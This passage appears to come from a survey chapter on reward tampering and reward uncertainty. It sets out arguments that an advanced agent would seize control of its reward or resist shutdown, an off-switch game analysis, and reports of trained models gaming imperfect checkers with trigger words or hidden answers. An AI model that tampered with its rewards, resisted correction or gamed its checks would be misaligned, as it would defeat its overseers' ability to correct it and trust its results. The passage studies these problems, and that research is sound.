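In the cases discussed so far, the designers decide what the agent's objective refers to. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn this from its rewards. In its main example, a device displays a number that rates how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number it reads as its reward.

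Two hypotheses about the agent's goal fit all its past data. The goal could depend on the state of the world that the device reports (the intended-outcome hypothesis) or on the number that the agent receives (the received-number hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If it then receives a 1, it will favour the received-number hypothesis, and from then on it has a reason to control the camera.

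This test can be worthwhile even if the agent finds the received-number hypothesis implausible. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 per step by honest work. Covering the camera would earn 1 per step if the received number counts, and 0 if the outcome counts. If the agent gives the received-number hypothesis probability p, testing for one step and then taking the better course has an expected total reward of 1,000p + 799.2(1 − p), compared with 800 for never testing. The test is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 0.4%. With a million steps left, the threshold is about four in a million.

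The argument rests on several assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- It is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the received-number hypothesis.
- The test is cheap on either hypothesis.
- Its actions are varied enough that, unless theory rules out taking control of the reward, some course of action probably achieves it.
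- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

An agent that could secure its reward in this way would also have reason to guard it against interference for as long as possible. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) make a similar case about AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The hypotheses AIXI considers include "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Since that is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it, and will then look for a way to control which key is pressed.

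One weak point is how the agent interprets the test. If it treats each reward as a direct observation of its goal, a 1 from a piece of paper refutes the intended-outcome hypothesis. But an agent that allows for corrupt rewards can keep that hypothesis by supposing that the paper produced a false signal. This explanation and the rival hypothesis both predict a 1 with certainty, so the test leaves their odds unchanged.

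Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation can refute the received-number hypothesis, but for this agent none can confirm it either. The agent's prior therefore determines which hypothesis it favors, as it did between mirror processes that produced identical signals. So the argument depends mostly on the assumption about built-in bias. The conclusion would not hold if designers could give the agent a suitable bias, though it is hard to specify "the intended outcome" to an agent that has to learn what that is.

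In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner disputes the starting point, arguing that reward need not become a trained system's goal. In ordinary training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust a neural network. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot could later learn exactly how the button works and still have no reason to seize it.

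Turner's reply seems right about what reward does in this kind of training, but it doesn't show which goal a network will end up with. If a robot happens to tamper during training and receives a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to tampering. His reply also doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition chooses actions by their expected reward.

### An agent in a sealed room

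Designers can also accept that the agent will maximise its reward, but they can limit what it could gain by seizing control. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a setup in which the agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door can open. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

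By the time the agent can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are already fixed, so power outside the room is useless to it. Causal influence diagrams support this reasoning, but they describe how the world actually works, and the agent acts on its beliefs about the world.

Those beliefs could go wrong in a way that resembles the test with the piece of paper. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator gives, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit the data equally well if nobody has ever altered the memory. If the reward is the stored number, the agent might gain by persuading the operator to do something, after leaving the room, that leads to someone changing that number.

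Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. They represent each hypothesis as a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and they make its weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. Ten extra cells reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 1,000 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1.

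The main theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches one. The proof assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that every sufficiently accurate but harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. As indirect support for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that, among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

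The agent also learns to do useful work. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from them. The share of these episodes falls towards zero, and in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

No computer could run this agent, and the theorem gives no guarantee about its early behaviour. The agent also still has a motive to manipulate the operator in the room. If it is rewarded for solving a problem, it has a reason to offer a convincing answer, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such failures by trial and error, because the agent would have no reason to seek power outside the room. They take blackmail more seriously, though they argue that the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing after leaving the room.

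### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns its reward from people may be able to change what they teach it. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only task is to sort pictures.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, state a condition that rules out this kind of gain. They call a learning process "unriggable" if no policy shifts its expected result. With two candidate reward functions, this means that for each candidate R,

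Σ P(h | π) P(R | h)

must be the same for every policy π. The sum runs over complete histories h, and P(R | h) is the probability that the agent ends up giving to R. This extends the expectation condition from the betting arguments to every policy the agent could choose.

The robot that asked its supervisor a leading question shows how an agent can violate the condition. Suppose the robot can make ten paper clips or four pencils, and the supervisor is equally likely to want either. Each item is worth 1 if it is the kind she wants and 0 otherwise. She answers a neutral question truthfully. When asked a leading question, she always says "paper clips" if she wants paper clips, and says it 80% of the time if she wants pencils.

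| | Neutral question | Leading question, answer taken at face value | Leading question, pressure allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she answers "paper clips" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of paper clips after that answer | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Average final probability of paper clips | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value the robot expects | 7 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

A robot that takes answers at face value asks the leading question because it expects 9.4 instead of 7, but it will average only 5.4 by the supervisor's actual wishes. A robot with the right likelihoods can't shift its beliefs on average by choosing a question, so asking the leading one gains it nothing and loses useful information.

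Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent that can steer its learning may even choose an option that is worse by every standard it considers possible. Suppose a robot can make ten paper clips, and its supervisor awards either one point per clip or one point per clip plus a bonus of five. The robot thinks these rules are equally likely, so it expects 12.5 points. If it could give up one clip to raise the chance that she says "bonus" to 90%, and it treated her answer as correct, it would expect 13.5. It would therefore give up the clip, although nine clips score one point less than ten under either rule.

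The condition isn't enough. A robot could toss a coin instead of asking its supervisor, and treat heads as the answer "paper clips". The average final probability would still be 0.5, and the robot would expect the same 7 as if it had asked. But it would get 3.5 when scored by the supervisor's actual wishes. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", which requires the agent to learn its reward from facts about its environment. They prove that any uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

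Several designs aim to remove the motive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter used a consistency constraint on signals in value reinforcement learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that uses the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. *Value learners & wireheading* similarly proposes predicting the updates with a model that omits the agent's influence on them, even though that model is false. Such an agent gains nothing by pressing the magic button. But it may also ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

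### Doubt as a reason to accept correction

An agent that resists being switched off also interferes with what people can teach it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how doubt about the reward can give an agent a reason not to resist. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If U is the plan's value to her and she always decides correctly, letting her decide gains the robot

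E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the plan might be good or might be harmful.

Suppose the robot's plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 and switching off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 6 if she always stops a harmful plan and allows a good one. If she decides wrongly with probability e, deferring to her is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the plan is more likely to help than to harm, it should defer only if her error rate is lower than its own probability that the plan is harmful.

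Deference therefore depends on the robot's beliefs being roughly right. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a programming error in the robot's model of the reward removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's reward function while helping her.)

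For example, suppose a faulty prior makes the robot 99.9% sure that a harmful plan is good, and that the person errs 2% of the time. Even after she tells it to stop, the robot remains about 95% sure that the plan is good, so it will ignore the command if it can. If the prior gives zero probability to the plan being harmful, no number of commands will change the robot's belief. Carey argues that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, rather than that of an entire prior and reward model.

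Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection from full updating applies even without a programming error. An uncertain robot has a reason to defer to a person who knows something it doesn't, but it also has a reason to learn what she knows. Once it has learned all it can from her, her decisions give it no new information, and it loses that reason to defer.

Suppose the robot in the example sees three independent pieces of evidence that each favour the plan by 4:1. Its probability that the plan is good rises from 0.6 to about 0.99. Before this evidence, deferring to someone who errs 2% of the time was worth 3.8 more than acting, but afterwards it is worth about 0.1 less.

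This would be harmless if the robot's model were correct, because the robot would then usually be right to go ahead. But people most need an off switch when the model is wrong, and a robot with a wrong model can become just as confident. The observer who considered only two biased coins was usually almost certain that the coin was one of them, although it was fair.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a safeguard that doesn't rely on the robot remaining unsure of its reward. The robot learns its reward from people, but when it plans, it ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the robot therefore has no motive to stop the user from replacing that process with one that simply outputs whatever reward function the user has installed.

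## Does representing doubt about rewards help trained systems?

A training program scores a modern language model's answers and adjusts the model's neural network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes down a prior over reward functions for the model. Researchers who want to allow for false rewards usually build the doubt into the training program, which discounts or corrects each score before using it.

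Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The checker might compare a mathematical answer with a stored solution, or run tests on code. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

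### How often checkers are wrong

A checker makes a false positive when it passes a wrong answer and a false negative when it fails a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that different kinds of checker tend to make different mistakes. Checkers that use rules to match answers mostly make false negatives, for example because "0.5" doesn't look like "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

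Tests for code often pass incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### Correcting the reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel, much like the robot's reward channel. Let R be the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ₀ be the probability that a wrong answer passes and ρ₁ the probability that a right answer fails. The observed reward then averages ρ₀ for wrong answers and 1 − ρ₁ for right ones, which we can write as

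E[R_obs | R] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R

Solving for R gives the corrected reward:

R_corrected = (R_obs − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Suppose 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right answers fail. The corrected reward is then (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and about −0.14 for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

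The corrected reward is right only on average, and it varies widely when the checker is poor. If the checker passes 40% of wrong answers and fails 50% of right ones, a pass gives a reward of 6 and a fail gives −4. The corrected reward is also not the probability that the answer is right, which would depend on how often the model gets such problems right as well.

Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the usual training update by ρ₁ after a pass and by ρ₁ − 1 after a fail. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average to zero for right answers and to −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, right answers become more likely.

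To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random 10% of the answers that the checker failed. Suppose the checker passes 600 answers and fails 400, and the second model overturns 8 of the 40 it rechecks. Applying that proportion to all 400 failures gives an estimated 80 wrongly failed answers and a false-negative rate of 80/(80 + 600), or about 12%. The program averages this estimate over recent steps because the rate can change as the model being trained learns. The method assumes that the second model is right and that the checker almost never passes a wrong answer. Estimating the false-positive rate usually requires a set of answers that someone has already labelled correctly.

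### Results with real checkers

Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct first answers across six benchmarks. "Second opinions" means the only correction was that the small model could overturn a fail.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Second opinions | Second opinions and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
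| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, the correction improved results for two models and slightly worsened them for the other two.

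The benefit was much larger when the researchers deliberately added errors to the rewards, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these rewards without a correction cut its score on a separate set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 74%.

It is less clear why the correction works. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score and divides by its spread. If two of four answers pass, those two end up at +1 and the others at −1, whether or not the program corrected the scores first. Cai and colleagues noticed that this step cancels their correction, so they leave it out, but part of the improvement could then come from leaving it out rather than from knowing the error rates. They also found that the second method gave similar results for estimated false-negative rates around the true 20%,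 so the exact estimate doesn't seem to matter much.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The first equation supports this reading. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers without reversing it, as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below one.

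Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one suggestion is that the model had already seen the problems. Three of the four models in the table belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the gains over the untrained models.

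### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with random reward errors and no correction. The outcome depends on J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the same quantity that appears in the corrected reward. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

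Some experiments fit the theory well. Gupta and Joshi report that training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With half the rewards flipped, J is zero, and the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the theory doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

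### Errors that the model can learn to cause

The correction assumes that the checker's errors are unrelated to how the model writes its answers. Suppose instead that the checker passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and that 10% of wrong answers contain it. It passes no other wrong answers, and it fails 20% of right answers without the phrase. The average error rates are about the same as before, so the correction still gives a pass a reward of 1.29.

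A wrong answer with the phrase always passes and earns 1.29, while a right answer without it earns 1 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and eventually every answer may contain it. If that happens, the false-positive rate is 100% and the false-negative rate is zero, which makes the denominator of the corrected reward zero. Even a perfect estimate of the error rates would be useless, because every answer would get the same score.

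The robot in the shower had the same problem. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains in such cases, and that it depends on how strongly the checker's errors are associated with features of the answer among equally correct answers. They tested one milder case, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Their second method averaged 31.9%, compared with 17.6% without a correction. However, the false-positive rate stayed at 20%, so they didn't test a case where a particular phrase gets wrong answers accepted.

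Egashira and colleagues tested such errors by adding flaws to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors and rejections based on format mostly delayed learning. Accepting answers that were only close to correct made learning stop early, because within about 50 steps almost every answer passed.

The effect of a trigger word depended on what the model associated with it. When the checker passed anything containing "Certainly", the model usually added the word to otherwise sensible working, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

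The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers made the checker stricter by having it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. The checker gave fewer false positives at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the errors pushed its answers consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most early stops into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The perfect checker has much the same role as the safe states in a corrupt-reward decision process.

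Some real flaws in rewards don't get worse during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that were accidentally too lenient, and found that none of three model families learned to exploit them more over time. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance, which an average would have hidden.

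Repairing the checker can work better than correcting its scores. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained language-model judges on inputs known to fool them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets, although a new search found inputs that still fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of how either of Cai's corrections handles false positives that a model can learn to exploit.

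### Reward models that disagree

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. After enough training, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, which is called overoptimisation.

One response is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Ensembles almost always did better than a single model. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, picking the answer with the highest average score still led to overoptimisation, but the two more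 cautious rules avoided it. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. These tests used a separate reward model in place of human judgment. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results using fewer computing resources, with one network that had three output layers.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed how the three rules are related. If r is the uncertain reward, their cautious score is

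−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score, like the worst-case agent that never opened the door to the hall. If the reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0:

| β | Cautious score | Average minus variance penalty |
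|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the score below the lowest score from any of the ten models, which shows that a normal distribution describes this disagreement poorly. The paper contains no training experiments, and according to the paper, the formula is only as good as the uncertainty estimate it receives. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

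### A Bayesian reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model with built-in uncertainty. The model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by a shared list of weights. Both lists have probability distributions instead of fixed values, and the prior makes most entries likely to be close to zero. This is meant to stop the model from relying on superficial features such as length.

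The researchers trained versions of this model on 40,000 comparisons and measured how often it chose the preferred answer. The version built on Gemma 2B, a small language model, scored 74.2% on held-out comparisons, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a separate test, RewardBench, it scored 72.5%, against 64.5% for the ordinary model and 65.2% for the ensemble. The model also held up better when the researchers deliberately mislabeled up to 40% of the training comparisons. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

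The evidence from training language models with it is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two models across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list average out to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for most of the first model's gain. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the first model's new answers in 51% of cases and its original answers in 31%, with the rest tied. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

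These results also don't show how much representing uncertainty helped, because forcing most factors towards zero could reduce the bias towards long answers even in a model without probability distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses doubt more directly, by reducing a reward when the reward model is unsure or when human preferences are uncertain.

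### When the models agree on the same mistake

Disagreement can only reveal errors that the reward models don't share. Suppose that model i gives an answer the score

rᵢ = R + b + eᵢ

where R is the true value, b is an error common to all the models, and eᵢ is that model's own error. The variance between the scores depends only on the eᵢ, however large b is. If R is 0.2, b is 0.6 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the scores average about 0.8 and their variance is only 0.0025. Subtracting that variance barely changes the score, which is still four times the true value.

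Shared errors are likely because the reward models usually learn from the same data and often start from the same network. If the people who labelled the data tended to prefer long answers, every reward model can learn the same preference. Training a language model on their scores then favours the answers that the shared error overrates most, and the error doesn't show up as disagreement between the reward models.

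Judges from different developers can have this problem too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between every pair of judges would produce the same loss of information. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what nine independent judges would achieve.

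A model that grades itself is in a worse position. One method treats the model's most common answer to a problem as the right one. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Adding a formal proof checker to this method brought the results for three models almost level with training on the true answers.

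### Exploits in recent models

Recent reports show that the problem isn't confined to artificial checkers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with software tools exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models new problems in an environment that hid the answers securely. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems.

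These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what the models can access, so the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) doesn't conclude from comparisons between models that exploitation generally rises or falls with scale. Gupta and Joshi also report that models can learn to exploit their scoring from examples. After training on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained exploits, two of six models began doing so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

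### Does the trained model itself have doubts?

In all the training methods described here, the training program or the reward model represents the uncertainty. The language model receives corrected or reduced updates, but it needn't represent the checker's error rates or the fact that a correction took place. If the developers later discover that the checker was broken, they can't simply tell the model and expect it to undo what it learned, as the robot with a sensor model did, so they may have to retrain it.

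Exploiting a checker doesn't show that a model doubts its rewards either. The model might have learned that the score and the intended result can differ, or it might be repeating behaviour that training rewarded. Gui favours the second explanation and describes attempts to exploit checkers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers were available.

The closest evidence comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi describe. Researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracked exploitation during training. Reducing the reward for answers that showed this pattern cut the exploit rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The pattern is useful in training, but it isn't a probability that the reward is false.

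If a model's doubt is calibrated, about 20% of the rewards it considers 20% likely to be false should turn out to be false. Its estimates should also change when it learns something new about the checker, and they should affect what it does. None of these experiments tests for this, so they provide no evidence that the trained models have calibrated doubts about their inputs or rewards.
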